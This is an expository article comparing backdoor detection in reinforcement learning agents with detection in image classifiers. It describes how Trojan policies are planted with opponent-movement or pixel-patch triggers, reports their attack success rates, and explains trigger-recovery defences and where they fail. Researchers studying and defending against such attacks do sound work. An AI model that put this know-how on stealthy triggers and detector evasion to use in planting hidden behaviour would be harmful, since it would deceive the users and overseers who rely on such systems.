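# Why Backdoors Are Harder to Detect in Reinforcement Learning Agents than in Image Classifiers

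## Backdoors, policies and value networks

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that somebody plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the model receives a particular input, called the trigger. Researchers first described backdoors in 2017, in image classifiers. A backdoored classifier labels photographs correctly unless they contain the trigger, such as a small patch of pixels in one corner, in which case it gives the label the attacker chose. Within a few years, other researchers had planted backdoors in reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to play games, walk or control traffic. An agent with a backdoor, called a Trojan agent, behaves normally until it encounters its trigger and then starts to fail.

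Finding the trigger in a backdoored image classifier is a well-studied problem. In *PolicyCleanse* (2022), published at the computer-vision conference ICCV in October 2023, Guo, Li and colleagues argued that the problem is harder in reinforcement learning for two reasons. First, the defender has to search a larger space. An image classifier's trigger is "stateless", meaning that it is contained in a single image, whereas an agent's trigger can be a sequence of actions. The defender does not know the sequence's length, and each action may be a point in a continuous space instead of a choice from a short list. Second, the defender cannot use the agent's value network, which estimates how well the agent can expect to do from its present position. Guo and colleagues give each reason in one sentence and do not explain why the value network is unavailable. Their argument concerns games in which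 two agents compete, not reinforcement learning as a whole.

### Agents, rewards and returns

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard loop. At each step, the agent receives an observation that reveals all or part of the world's state. An agent in a maze, for example, sees only what is in front of it, and a view with a door in it could belong to many different places. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, maps what the agent has observed to an action. The world then moves to a new state, the agent receives a reward (a number), and the loop repeats until the episode ends, for instance because somebody has won.

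Training aims to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode, with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, $\gamma = 0.99$ and the only reward is 1, given at the goal. An agent that reaches the goal in 15 steps earns $0.99^{15} = 0.86$, slightly more than the 0.84 it would earn in 17 steps. As a rule of thumb, an agent looks $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. Guo and colleagues train with $\gamma = 0.995$, which gives about 200 steps.

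An image classifier labels each picture independently, whereas an agent's action changes what the agent will see next. A bad action may do no harm until several steps later, as when a robot leans too far and then falls over.

Researchers usually model two competing agents as a two-player Markov game. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021), which introduced backdoors triggered by an opponent's behaviour, defines the game by a set of states $S$, a set of actions for each player ($A_1$ and $A_2$), a transition function $T$, and a reward function for each player ($R_1$ and $R_2$). The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and both players' current actions.

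Run to Goal, one of their test games, is a small example. Two simulated robots face each other on flat ground between two parallel finish lines. The first to reach the line behind its opponent wins, so each has to get past the other. In the version with four-legged robots, an action is a list of eight real numbers, one for each joint, and an observation is a list of 122 numbers. The humanoid robots have 17 joints and observations of 380 numbers.

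At each step, red and blue pick their eight numbers at the same time. The physics simulator then computes where both bodies end up, and each robot gets a reward and a new observation. Blue never receives red's numbers, so red's choice can affect blue's policy only through blue's next observation. If red shifts its weight to the left, that observation shows red's body slightly further left.

If red's policy $\pi_2$ stays fixed, the game collapses into an ordinary one-player problem for blue, with red as part of the scenery:

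$$T_1(s' \mid s, a_1) = \sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2 \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$$

The sum runs over red's possible actions and becomes an integral if they are continuous. Attackers and defenders both use this reduction. Wang and colleagues hold the opponent fixed to train a policy that loses quickly, and a defender can freeze a suspect agent and train an opponent against it.

### What the value network does, and where it goes

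The value of a state under a policy $\pi$ is the expected return from that state when the agent follows $\pi$, $V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$. A value network is a neural network that estimates this value. In Run to Goal, it should give blue a high value when blue is one stride from the line and red is lying on the ground.

Actor-critic methods, a large family of training algorithms, use such a network to judge the policy as it learns. The policy is the actor and the value network is the critic. In the simplest version that Murphy describes, the actor takes an action, a reward $r_t$ arrives, and the world moves from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$. The training program then computes

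$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

which compares how things look after the action with how they looked before it. Suppose the critic put blue's prospects at 0.50, blue took a step that earned no reward, and the critic now puts them at 0.60. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta_t$ comes to $0.594 - 0.50 = 0.094$. Things went better than forecast, so the program makes that action more likely in that state. A negative $\delta_t$ would have made it less likely. The program also uses $\delta_t$ to correct the critic, nudging its old estimate of 0.50 up towards 0.594. The actor thus gets a verdict at every step and does not have to wait for the end of the episode.

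The critic is needed only during training. Afterwards, the agent uses its policy to choose actions from its observations, without computing $V$. Two papers on different applications divide the roles this way. *Look Forward to Walk Backward* (2026), on robot walking, uses the critic only for training and limits the actor to signals available on the deployed robot. *EVOL* (2026), on planning a student's path through a course, runs only the actor in the deployed system.

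Both systems also give the critic information that the actor never gets. The critic in *EVOL* sees how a simulated student's mastery changes from step to step, which a real tutoring system could not observe in advance. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) proves a benefit of this design for a simple class of critics: access to the true state removes an error that otherwise arises when different situations look alike to the agent. Even if a defender obtained such a critic, they would still need the simulator's private information to run it.

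Suppliers therefore commonly leave out the value network, but practice varies. Murphy describes designs in which the policy and the value estimate are two outputs of one network. A supplier who ships that whole network also ships the value estimate, unless somebody removes the second output. In other cases, there may be no value network to ship. Wang and colleagues train the final Trojan agent to copy recorded actions, using a loss that contains no value estimate. A defender would want the value network mainly because its estimates might reveal a problem before the rewards do.

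### The Trojan policy and its triggers

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, give a general definition of a backdoored policy. Write $x$ for an ordinary input and $f_\delta(x)$ for the same input with the trigger $\delta$ applied. The backdoored policy $\pi^{bd}$ then satisfies two conditions:

$$\pi^{bd}(\cdot \mid x) \approx \pi^{clean}(\cdot \mid x), \qquad \pi^{bd}(\cdot \mid f_\delta(x)) \approx \pi^{target}(\cdot \mid f_\delta(x))$$

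The first condition keeps the backdoor out of sight in ordinary testing, and the second makes it work. For competitive games Guo and colleagues, following Wang and colleagues, write the Trojan policy as a function with two cases:

$$\pi_T(s) = \begin{cases} \pi_{fail}(s) & \text{if triggered} \\ \pi_{win}(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_{win}$ is a competent policy that tries to beat the opponent, and $\pi_{fail}$ is a policy that the attacker trained to lose as fast as possible.

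An attacker could program the two-case policy directly, with an if-statement and a variable that records whether the trigger has occurred. Wang and colleagues reject this because anyone who examined the program would notice the branch. They instead train a single network to imitate the policy, so a defender has only weights to inspect.

In Run to Goal, the trigger actions may end well before the robot falls, so the latest observation may not show whether the trigger has occurred, and the network needs a memory of earlier observations. Wang and colleagues use an LSTM, a type of network that carries a memory from step to step, and they want $\pi_{fail}$ to lose quickly because that memory fades. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the notation by including the trigger's status in the state. States are then either normal, where $\pi_{win}$ acts, or triggered, where $\pi_{fail}$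 acts.

One of the two main kinds of trigger is the observation trigger, which is added directly to what the agent sees. Yu and colleagues give the example of a 3 × 3 pixel patch in the upper left corner of the image. The patch changes the image but doesn't affect the game. In the equations of *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which deals with agents that control mobile radio networks, the agent perceives an altered state $s_t + f(s_{0:t})$ and acts on it, while the environment continues from the true state $s_t$.

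In an action-sequence trigger, another player changes the game itself by making several moves in a row, which the Trojan agent perceives only through their effects. Yu and colleagues illustrate a trigger that lasts four consecutive steps, while Guo and colleagues use 25 by default in their experiments. The attacker needs no access to the victim's sensors, which matters when the victim does more than play video games. Wang and colleagues give the example of traffic, where an adversary can drive a car to change what another car's camera captures but cannot make a landmark disappear.

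The line between observation triggers and action-sequence triggers is a little blurred. Some attacks use a sequence of altered observations, which Yu and colleagues class with action sequences as "sequential" triggers. Chen and colleagues instead treat the pixel patch as a trigger of length one, where the attacker's "action" is to decide whether and where to place the patch. On that view, the search for a patch backdoor in an Atari agent is much closer to the search in an image classifier than to the one in Run to Goal. The argument about search size therefore applies only to reinforcement learning agents with action-sequence triggers. Guo and colleagues more or less concede this when they set aside earlier defences against observation triggers as belonging to a different setting.

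### Who supplies the policy, and what the defender holds

Backdoors are a practical worry because people run agents they did not train. Chen and colleagues point out that training takes a great deal of interaction data, reward design and tuning, so practitioners get ready-made policies from vendors and public repositories. Wang and colleagues assume a user who wants a policy for some task and a malicious developer who either trains one on commission or offers a finished one for download. The developer can depart from normal training in any way. The user can spot odd structures in the program but cannot find a backdoor in the weights of a neural network.

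The value network would be missing under this arrangement because the developer ran the training and need only hand over the policy. Users have access to more of the trained system when the attack comes through other parts of the supply chain. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) considers, among other things, compromised libraries and other components that users build into their own training. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), the untrusted party supplies only an opponent to train against. That opponent has the same observations and actions available as an honest one, and it instils the backdoor through how it plays. Users who run the training themselves would normally hold the weights and whatever critic the algorithm used, so the second half of the original claim would not apply to them.

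A defender's options depend on which of the following are to hand.

| Resource | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Query access | Running the agent and watching its actions and rewards |
| Simulator | Trying out candidate triggers safely, as often as the budget permits |
| Policy weights | Inspecting the network's internal activity, computing gradients, retraining |
| Value network | Reading an estimate of the return the agent can expect |
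| Clean data | Learning what the agent's trigger-free behaviour looks like |
| Known clean agents | Comparing the suspect with agents that have no backdoor |

Guo and colleagues assume that the defender can run the suspect agent in its environment and see observations, transitions and rewards, but cannot access the training process. Chen and colleagues assume query access and a simulator. *PolicyGuard* (2026) also assumes a clean environment for testing and no access to the agent's parameters. The defender in *ORAN-DEFEND* has only a black-box agent and a limited number of clean episodes, perhaps recorded in a controlled test cell before the agent is deployed. Query access also varies somewhat, since the detector of Yu and colleagues needs the probability that the policy assigns to each action, while other methods need only the action it takes.

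Many defences require more than this. Chen and colleagues compare eight earlier ones, a few of them designed for classifiers, and find that six need the model's weights and five need clean data. One of the eight learns to distinguish Trojan agents from benign ones, so it needs a labelled collection of both, which someone who has downloaded a single policy is unlikely to have. The comparison lists *PolicyCleanse* among the methods that need weights, although Guo and colleagues state that their detector does not. Both can be true, because *PolicyCleanse* also repairs the agent after detection, which involves retraining it.

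Chen and colleagues do not include the value network among the resources they compare. A defender who has every parameter of the policy has what the literature calls white-box access, but may not have a value network.

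## Attack experiments: opponents whose movements are the trigger

The detection problem that Guo and colleagues described in 2022 came from one attack, BackdooRL, which Wang and colleagues published at the IJCAI conference in 2021. They planted backdoors in agents playing four games, and in each game the victim won far less often after its opponent performed the trigger. Later detection work builds on this experiment. For example, Chen and colleagues follow its design when they model triggers made of an opponent's behaviour.

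### Four games and a pause

The games run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Two are versions of Run to Goal, one with four-legged "ants" and one with humanoids. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line behind a humanoid blocker. The game cannot end in a tie. In Sumo, two humanoids face each other in a round arena, and a player wins by touching its opponent and staying upright after the opponent falls. If the opponent falls before any contact, the game is a tie.

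Wang and colleagues chose an opponent standing still as the trigger for all four LSTM agents. Standing still looks less suspicious than a strange movement but still differs from how a normal opponent plays. The opponent paused at the start of the game, except in Sumo, where it paused about 60 steps in because the game is only a tie if the victim collapses before any contact. The researchers then ran 1,000 games in each environment.

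| Game | Wins, no trigger | Wins, trigger | Ties, no trigger | Ties, trigger | Losses, no trigger | Losses, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% | 23.8% | 5.1% | 2.4% | 45.0% | 73.8% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.1% | 9.9% | 0.7% | 69.3% | 52.2% | 20.8% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% | 0% | 0% | 50.1% | 83.0% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 42.2% | 54.7% | 29.7% | 34.4% |

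The victim's win rate fell by 17 to 37 percentage points, but many of the lost wins became ties, so a tester who counted only losses could underestimate the attack or even conclude that the trigger had helped the victim. In Sumo, ties rose by 12.5 points and losses by only 4.7. In the humanoid version of Run to Goal, the victim lost less often with the trigger than without it, because more than two thirds of the games ended in a tie.

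Without the trigger, the victim's win rate was within about one percentage point of a normal agent's in three of the games. But in Sumo, the victim won 28.1% of its matches and the normal agent won 35.5%, a gap too large to attribute to chance across 1,000 matches. The backdoor seems to have made the Sumo agent less skilled. A defender who has only the suspect agent would have trouble using this clue, because they wouldn't know what win rate to expect.

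The experiment has no control showing how a clean agent fares against an opponent that stops moving, because the baseline games were between two normal agents. A pause should usually help the other player, so it is unlikely to explain such large falls. But Wang and colleagues point out that a motionless ant blocks its opponent's path, so the pause alone may account for part of the change in that game.

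### Failing after the trigger has ended

Once the opponent starts moving again, only the LSTM's memory of the pause keeps the victim failing. According to Wang and colleagues, this memory lasts at most hundreds of steps. Their fast-failing policy took 40 steps on average to lose in Sumo, 54 and 63 in the other two humanoid games, and 223 in the ant game.

This delay makes testing slower and its results harder to interpret. An image classifier mislabels the same image that contains the trigger, so a defender who tests a patch sees the result immediately. In Run to Goal, the defender has to perform a candidate movement and then let the game continue. Guo and colleagues found that the failing policy's accumulated reward becomes clearly distinguishable only after about 40 steps. Even then, the defender cannot tell from the fall in reward which of the opponent's earlier moves caused it.

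An earlier experiment used recurrent memory for the same purpose in a simpler setting. In *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) trained an LSTM agent to cross a grid with holes in it, seeing only the three-by-three block of squares around itself. In their demonstration, a coloured patch appeared in the agent's view at step 12 and disappeared one step later. The agent then walked to the attacker's destination instead of the user's. Yang and colleagues add that an attacker could make the agent wait for a critical decision before changing course, or could plant a second trigger that returns it to normal behaviour, either of which would make the cause harder to trace.

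They also note that patterns nobody planted may activate the backdoor, which is a problem for the attacker because the user may stumble on one. This helps a defender, who needs to find only some input that sets off the bad behaviour, not necessarily the attacker's trigger. Guo and colleagues later called such an input a pseudo trigger.

Some backdoors in agents need no memory. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes policy-level backdoors, such as those of Wang and colleagues, from action-level ones. A policy-level backdoor might send a self-driving car to a hospital instead of a school, by whatever route. An action-level backdoor ties each trigger to one action, such as a sharp turn, and the attacker repeats the trigger to get the action again. A policy-level backdoor should be easier to notice once active, because a single trigger leads to a long run of bad decisions.

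### How long and how elaborate a trigger has to be

Wang and colleagues also varied the length of the pause. The table gives the victim's win rate for each length.

| Length of pause | Run to Goal (ants) | Run to Goal (humanoids) | You Shall Not Pass | Sumo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 40.9% | 11.2% | 27.8% | 15.9% |
| 10 steps | 31.7% | 14.9% | 19.9% | 8.7% |
| 30 steps | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
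| 50 steps | 17.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.1% |
| 100 steps | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.7% |

Longer pauses generally worked better, though not every increase helped, and they are easier for a person to see. The ants needed the longest pauses. Five steps lowered the victim's win rate by only nine points, whereas 100 steps left it winning one game in twenty. In Sumo, pauses longer than ten steps hardly changed the win rate, but they turned many ties into losses.

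Standing still is about the simplest trigger an opponent could perform. A 30-step trigger for an ant could in principle be any list of 240 numbers, eight for each step, but the planted one amounts to a single idle action repeated 30 times. Wang and colleagues also tried a shift to the left and a bent left arm. Both worked, and the victim won none of its You Shall Not Pass games with the bent-arm trigger. These triggers are also simple, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent can learn to respond to a complex sequence of different movements.

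In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu and co-authors tested an attack in which the untrusted party supplies only an opponent for the victim to train against. One experiment used the video game Pong, where a player can move up, move down or do nothing, so there are 27 possible three-move triggers. The attacker wanted the victim to respond to the trigger by moving down three times. The victim did so 65.1% of the time when the trigger was "up, up, up", but only 14.5% of the time for each of "up, up, down" and "down, nothing, up". They explain that repeated moves produce a larger visible effect, which the agent can recognise more easily.

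Small differences in these results mean little, because the paper gives 67.3% in one table and 39.7% in another for the same trigger, "nothing, nothing, nothing", and the same response. Both figures are still far above 14.5%. If the pattern holds beyond Pong, attackers have a reason to choose simple triggers, and a defender who tries repeated moves first will search a much smaller space than the theoretical one. An attacker who expects this could choose a mixed sequence and accept a lower success rate.

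### Retraining without knowing the trigger

Wang and colleagues tested whether ordinary retraining removes backdoors, which would make it unnecessary to find the trigger. They fine-tuned each victim for 200 epochs on 1,000 games of normal play. The victim's win rate when the trigger was present rose from 23.8% to 39.0% in the ant game, from 10.9% to 22.5% in Sumo and from 17.0% to 23.8% in You Shall Not Pass. In the humanoid version of Run to Goal it fell from 9.9% to 5.0%, which they attributed to overfitting. Another 500 epochs changed the results by no more than about one percentage point.

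They suggest that fine-tuning strengthens the winning policy but can't remove the failing one, because the trigger rarely occurs in normal games. *Fox in the Henhouse* reports a similar result in the Atari game Surround. After retraining for 128,000 steps against normal players, the trigger still worked 69.5% of the time, down from 83.2%. In both cases retraining weakened the backdoor without removing it, so a defender still has reason to look for the trigger.

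### Patches, and triggers no single observation contains

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) instead used an observation trigger, a three-by-three-pixel patch, in agents that played six Atari games. The attack altered as little as 0.025% of the training data. With the patch in every frame, the backdoored Breakout agents lost a life after 20 to 26 frames on average. A clean agent shown the same patch lasted 723 frames, so the patch does not simply confuse any agent that sees it.

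Kiourti and colleagues then tried to recover the patch with Neural Cleanse, a method for image classifiers that searches for a small pattern that pushes every input towards one label. They treated each of the game's actions as a label. The method found something close to the real patch when the attacker had tied it to one action, but failed when the patch made the agent act at random, because there was no single action to search for. This difficulty is separate from the two that Guo and colleagues list, long sequences and a missing value network. Kiourti and colleagues also warned that the defences known in 2019 all assumed discrete outputs, an assumption that would not hold for agents with continuous actions.

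An attacker can also spread a trigger over several observations without controlling an opponent. In *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), the victim assigns incoming jobs to machines in a simulated cloud-computing service. The trigger is a set of numerical relations among four to six successive inputs. In one example, the second value is slightly lower than the first, the third is 90 to 100 higher than the second, and the fourth is 12 to 25 lower than the third. A malicious customer could produce such a pattern through their requests.

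The backdoor worked 97.5% of the time on average, and without the trigger the agent kept 97.8% of a normal agent's performance. A defender who checked observations one at a time would miss the trigger, because it consists only of relations between observations. But those relations allow ranges of values, so many different sequences count as the trigger, and a search could succeed by finding any of them. The bad decisions last only as long as the attacker specifies, between three and seven steps in the main tests, so they may barely affect an average taken over 1,000 jobs. The attackers kept both the trigger and its effect to ten steps or fewer because LSTM memory is limited.

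### Honest-looking opponents and teams

In *Fox in the Henhouse*, the attacker influences training only by playing against the victim, so a user who checks the training records for tampering will find nothing but legal moves. In the main experiments, the trigger is the attacker doing nothing for four consecutive steps, and the victim responds with a short series of harmful moves.

How often this worked depended on the game and the network. LSTM agents trained with the common algorithm PPO responded to the trigger 91.3% of the time in Boxing, 83.2% in Surround and 48.0% in Pong. Agents without an LSTM responded less often in every game, between 34% and 67% of the time. These agents receive the ten most recent frames at once, and a four-step trigger fits inside that window. An agent therefore needs some access to the recent past to recognise an action sequence, but not necessarily a recurrent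 memory. LSTM agents may have responded least often in Pong because a player can do well there while largely ignoring its opponent.

The same attack worked with continuous actions, in a two-player game called Simple Push where each action is a list of five numbers. After training in which the attacker used the trigger in 3% of its chances, the victim responded to it 78.0% of the time. But without the trigger, that victim played much worse than a clean agent, with an average return of −42.7 against −24.4. Liu and co-authors present the attack as equally effective here, which is fair for the response rate, but the victim's poor normal play makes the backdoor harder to conceal.

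In a team of agents, the backdoored agent may not be the one that visibly fails. *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) attacked teams playing the strategy game StarCraft by planting a backdoor in a single member. The trigger is a series of moves by one enemy unit, lasting four or five steps, at particular distances from the backdoored agent. On a map with eight agents per team and with one of the three training algorithms tested, a clean team won 95.6% of its games. A team with the backdoored agent won 93.7% without the trigger and 3.1% with it. In the games Fang and colleagues examined, the backdoored agent left the battle, lured teammates into bad positions, and was the last to die.

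The harm begins only after the trigger is complete. Fang and colleagues tested nine backdoored models with BIRD, a detector that constructs a pseudo trigger and checks for unusually large drops in reward while it is present. BIRD caught two of the nine. Fang and colleagues attribute the seven misses to the delay. That is plausible, but a test of one detector on nine models can't separate the delay from other features of team play. They also write that all existing defences assume that backdoor actions begin as soon as the trigger appears. That is too sweeping, since Guo and colleagues' detector waits 50 steps after its candidate trigger and measures the reward over that time.

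A trigger could also consist of simultaneous moves by several agents. *Fox in the Henhouse* defines a trigger of this kind with two attackers, which would give a defender more combinations to try at every step. But its four-player experiments use a single attacker, and the trigger in *BLAST* also comes from a single enemy unit, so neither paper shows that an agent can learn a joint trigger.

### Planting a trigger and finding one

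All of these attackers already knew the trigger, so their success rates measure how reliably an agent responds once somebody performs it, not how many attempts a defender would need to find it. Wang and colleagues showed that an opponent's behaviour can activate a backdoor, but they did not test any detection methods. An agent's good performance in normal games is also weak evidence that its backdoor is hard to detect. It shows that ordinary testing will probably miss the backdoor, but a defender can deliberately make an opponent do things that ordinary opponents never do.

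Some of the planted triggers might have been easy to find. A tester who thought to make the opponent stand still for 30 steps would probably have set off the backdoor in all four games that Wang and colleagues used, without a search algorithm. An attacker could choose a much more obscure trigger, within the limits of the agent's memory and training. How hard it would be to find depends on the number of possible triggers and on whether the defender can tell when a guess is close.

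## Analysis: searching for an image patch and for an action sequence

Neural Cleanse (2019), which Kiourti and colleagues used on their Atari agents, is the usual starting point for trigger recovery in image classifiers. Newer detectors perform better, but most follow the same basic approach, and Neural Cleanse shows why image triggers can be found at all.

### Neural Cleanse, step by step

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, reason from the size of the change that an attacker needs. In a clean traffic-sign classifier, it takes large changes to make every photograph come out as "yield". A backdoor creates a shortcut, because the trigger alone is enough, whatever the photograph shows. If $|T_t|$ is the size of the trigger for target class $t$, then the smallest change $\delta_t$ that sends all images to that class can't be any larger:

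$$\delta_t \le |T_t|$$

Attackers keep triggers small to hide them, so $\delta_t$ should be far smaller than $\delta$ for any other class. A defender can therefore measure $\delta$ for each class and look for an unusually small one, without knowing the trigger or the target in advance.

A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern $\Delta$ gives a colour for every pixel, and the mask $m$ gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the pattern replaces the original colour. The altered image is

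$$x' = (1 - m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

Where the mask is 0 the photograph stays as it was, and where it is 1 the pattern covers it completely. For each class $y_t$, the defender then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |m_{ij}|$$

Here $X$ is a set of clean images and $f$ is the classifier. The loss $\ell$ is large when the classifier gives the target class $y_t$ a low probability, so minimizing the first term favors triggers that work. The second term penalizes the area of the mask. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust its weight $\lambda$ during the search so that more than 99% of the images are still classified as $y_t$.

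The search uses ordinary gradient descent. The program applies the current mask and pattern to a batch of images, computes the loss, and works backwards through the network to find how a small change in each mask and pattern value would affect the loss. It then adjusts every value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process. In the traffic-sign task, the images measure 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so there are 3,072 pattern values and 1,024 mask values. A single backward pass gives a direction for all 4,096. The defender runs the search once for each of the 43 kinds of sign, which produces 43 masks.

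### How small is abnormally small?

To pick out the odd mask, Wang, Yao and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Take the total of each mask, find the median of those totals, and measure how far each total lies from it. The MAD is the median of these distances. The anomaly index of a class with mask total $s$ is

$$\frac{|s - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

If the totals follow a normal distribution, the constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations. A class counts as infected if its index is above 2 and its mask is unusually small.

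Suppose a classifier has seven classes and the searches return masks with totals of 12, 62, 66, 70, 75, 78 and 84. The median is 70. The distances from it are 58, 8, 4, 0, 5, 8 and 14, and their median is 8. The first class therefore gets an index of 58 / (1.4826 × 8) = 4.9, well over the threshold, while the class at 84 gets 1.2. An ordinary standard deviation would do worse here because the outlier inflates it, which leaves the first class only 2.3 standard deviations from the mean.

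The index depends on most classes being clean. If the attacker infects four of the seven classes, the totals might be 12, 13, 14, 15, 75, 78 and 84. The median then falls to 15, and the class at 12 gets an index of 0.7. To the defender, the masks of the three clean classes look unusually large, and no mask looks unusually small.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. The index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one. But in a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the method flagged 23 clean classes along with the infected one. Every recovered trigger worked on more than 97.5% of images, but some didn't match the ones the attacker had planted. In the two models from an attack that tunes the trigger to particular neurons, the planted masks totaled about 3,500, while the recovered ones totaled 311 and 574 and were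 in a different part of the image. These pseudo triggers exposed the backdoor just as well.

### Finding image triggers by queries alone

Neural Cleanse needs the classifier's weights to compute gradients, and most defenders of reinforcement learning agents don't have the agent's weights. But image trigger detection can still work without gradients, so access to gradients isn't what makes image triggers findable.

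*Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduces B3D, which minimises almost the same objective using only the class probabilities that the model returns. B3D keeps a probability that each mask pixel is switched on. It draws 50 random masks, queries the model to get the loss for each, and shifts the probabilities towards the masks with lower loss. It updates the pattern similarly, adding random noise and moving towards the noise that lowered the loss. B3D correctly classified 97.5% of CIFAR-10 models as clean or backdoored, against 95.0% for Neural Cleanse, and the two tied at 100% on traffic signs and 96.0% on ImageNet. A version that uses synthetic images in place of clean photographs did about as well.

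In a stricter case, the model returns only its final label. *AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) addresses this case. All three researchers co-authored *PolicyCleanse* shortly afterwards, so the claim that backdoors are harder to detect in agents comes from people who had just built an image detector. A label alone usually doesn't show whether a guess is close, because small changes to an image leave the label the same. *AEVA* therefore works near the boundary between two classes, where small changes do flip the label. The defender has ordinary images of the suspected target class and can use them to bring other images up to that boundary.

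From there, the program estimates which pixels matter most for crossing into the target class. In an infected class, the estimate tends to concentrate on the trigger's pixels, which produces a tall peak. In Guo, Li and Liu's test, about 47% of the peaks from infected classes were no higher than those from clean ones, so a single image is weak evidence. But if the peaks are independent, the chance that all six images give such low peaks is $0.47^6$, or about 1%. They apply the anomaly index to the highest peak in each class, with a threshold of 4. They correctly identified 91.7% of the infected CIFAR-10 models and 96.7% of those trained on two larger datasets. Accuracy fell as triggers grew, and the method became unreliable once three or more of CIFAR-10's ten classes were infected.

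More recently, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, made the question of near misses central. They want a trigger with a high attack success rate, meaning the share of images that it sends to the target class. This is a poor guide for a search because it moves in jumps. Suppose a change to the trigger raises the target's probability on some image from 0.10 to 0.20 and lowers the leading class from 0.85 to 0.75. The trigger has improved, but the label hasn't changed and neither has the success rate. They replace the count with a smooth score, averaged over $b$ images:

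$$\text{cASR} = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{x} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda\,\delta(x)}}$$

where $\delta(x)$ is the target's probability minus that of its strongest rival. In the example, $\delta$ rises from −0.75 to −0.55. With $\lambda = 5$, the image's contribution goes from 0.023 to 0.060, so the search can register the progress. The search is simulated annealing, which tries a random change, keeps it if the score improves, and sometimes keeps a worse one early on to avoid getting stuck.

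This method detected nearly all the backdoored models in a public competition dataset and struggled mainly with handwritten digits. Some planted patches there measured 10 × 10 pixels in a 28 × 28 image. A patch that large can turn one digit into another, so clean models appear to fail too. Popovic and colleagues also compared older methods on harder backdoors. Neural Cleanse detected 75% to 100% of models, depending on the dataset, when a patch affected every class, but at most 23% when it affected only one source class. AEVA did little better than guessing against triggers that warp the whole image.

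Backdoor detection in image classifiers is well studied but not solved. *DeBackdoor* needs a list of trigger types to search and may miss a type that isn't on it. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that composite triggers are hard to recover. Gradients also remain useful when the defender has access to them. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) still runs a search for each class and looks for an outlier, this time in CLIP, a model that matches images to text. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) instead checks incoming images after deployment by reconstructing suspicious regions and seeing whether the model's prediction changes.

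An action-sequence trigger, however obscure, has to consist of moves that the game allows. This gives an agent's defender one advantage over the defender of an image classifier, who has to guess whether the trigger is a patch, a colour filter, a warp or faint noise.

### Counting action sequences

Guo and colleagues base the first half of their claim on the size of the search space. A humanoid's action is a list of 17 numbers, so their default trigger of 25 steps has 425 numbers. Even if each number could take only three values, such as a full push one way, no push and a full push the other way, there would be $3^{425}$, or about $10^{203}$, possible sequences.

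The number looks decisive until one counts images in the same way.

| Search | Numbers to choose | Possibilities at three levels each |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, 25 steps | 200 | about $10^{95}$ |
| Humanoid, 25 steps | 425 | about $10^{203}$ |
| Traffic sign, 32 × 32 pixels, with mask | 4,096 | about $10^{1954}$ |
| Face photograph, 224 × 224 pixels, with mask | 200,704 | about $10^{95760}$ |

Neural Cleanse recovered working triggers in both image tasks, including the one with face photographs. Finding a trigger is harder in the humanoid task, even though the search involves fewer dimensions than it does for the photographs, so the number of dimensions does not explain the difference in difficulty.

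Image attackers mostly use small patches, and a defender who knew the patch's size would have fewer triggers to search. A 4 × 4 colour square in a traffic-sign image has 48 colour values and 841 possible positions. With three possible levels for each colour value, that gives about $10^{26}$ possibilities, far fewer than for the humanoid. But Neural Cleanse doesn't use that knowledge. It searches over the whole image and uses a penalty on the mask to shrink the trigger. The action triggers that people have planted are usually simple too, such as the motionless opponents used by Wang and colleagues.

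### What an unknown length costs

The claim also stresses that the defender doesn't know how long the trigger is. This adds surprisingly little to the count. Take a game with 3 possible actions and triggers of up to 25 steps. There are $3^{25}$ sequences of the full length, about 847 billion. Adding up every length from 1 to 25 gives

$$3 + 3^2 + \cdots + 3^{25} = \frac{3^{26} - 3}{2} \approx 1.5 \times 3^{25}$$

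or about 1.27 trillion. All the shorter sequences together come to only half as many as the longest ones. In general, with $K$ possible actions the ratio is close to $K/(K-1)$, so it shrinks as the number of actions grows. The humanoid has $3^{17}$ possible actions per step at three levels, about 129 million, and there the shorter sequences add less than one part in a hundred million.

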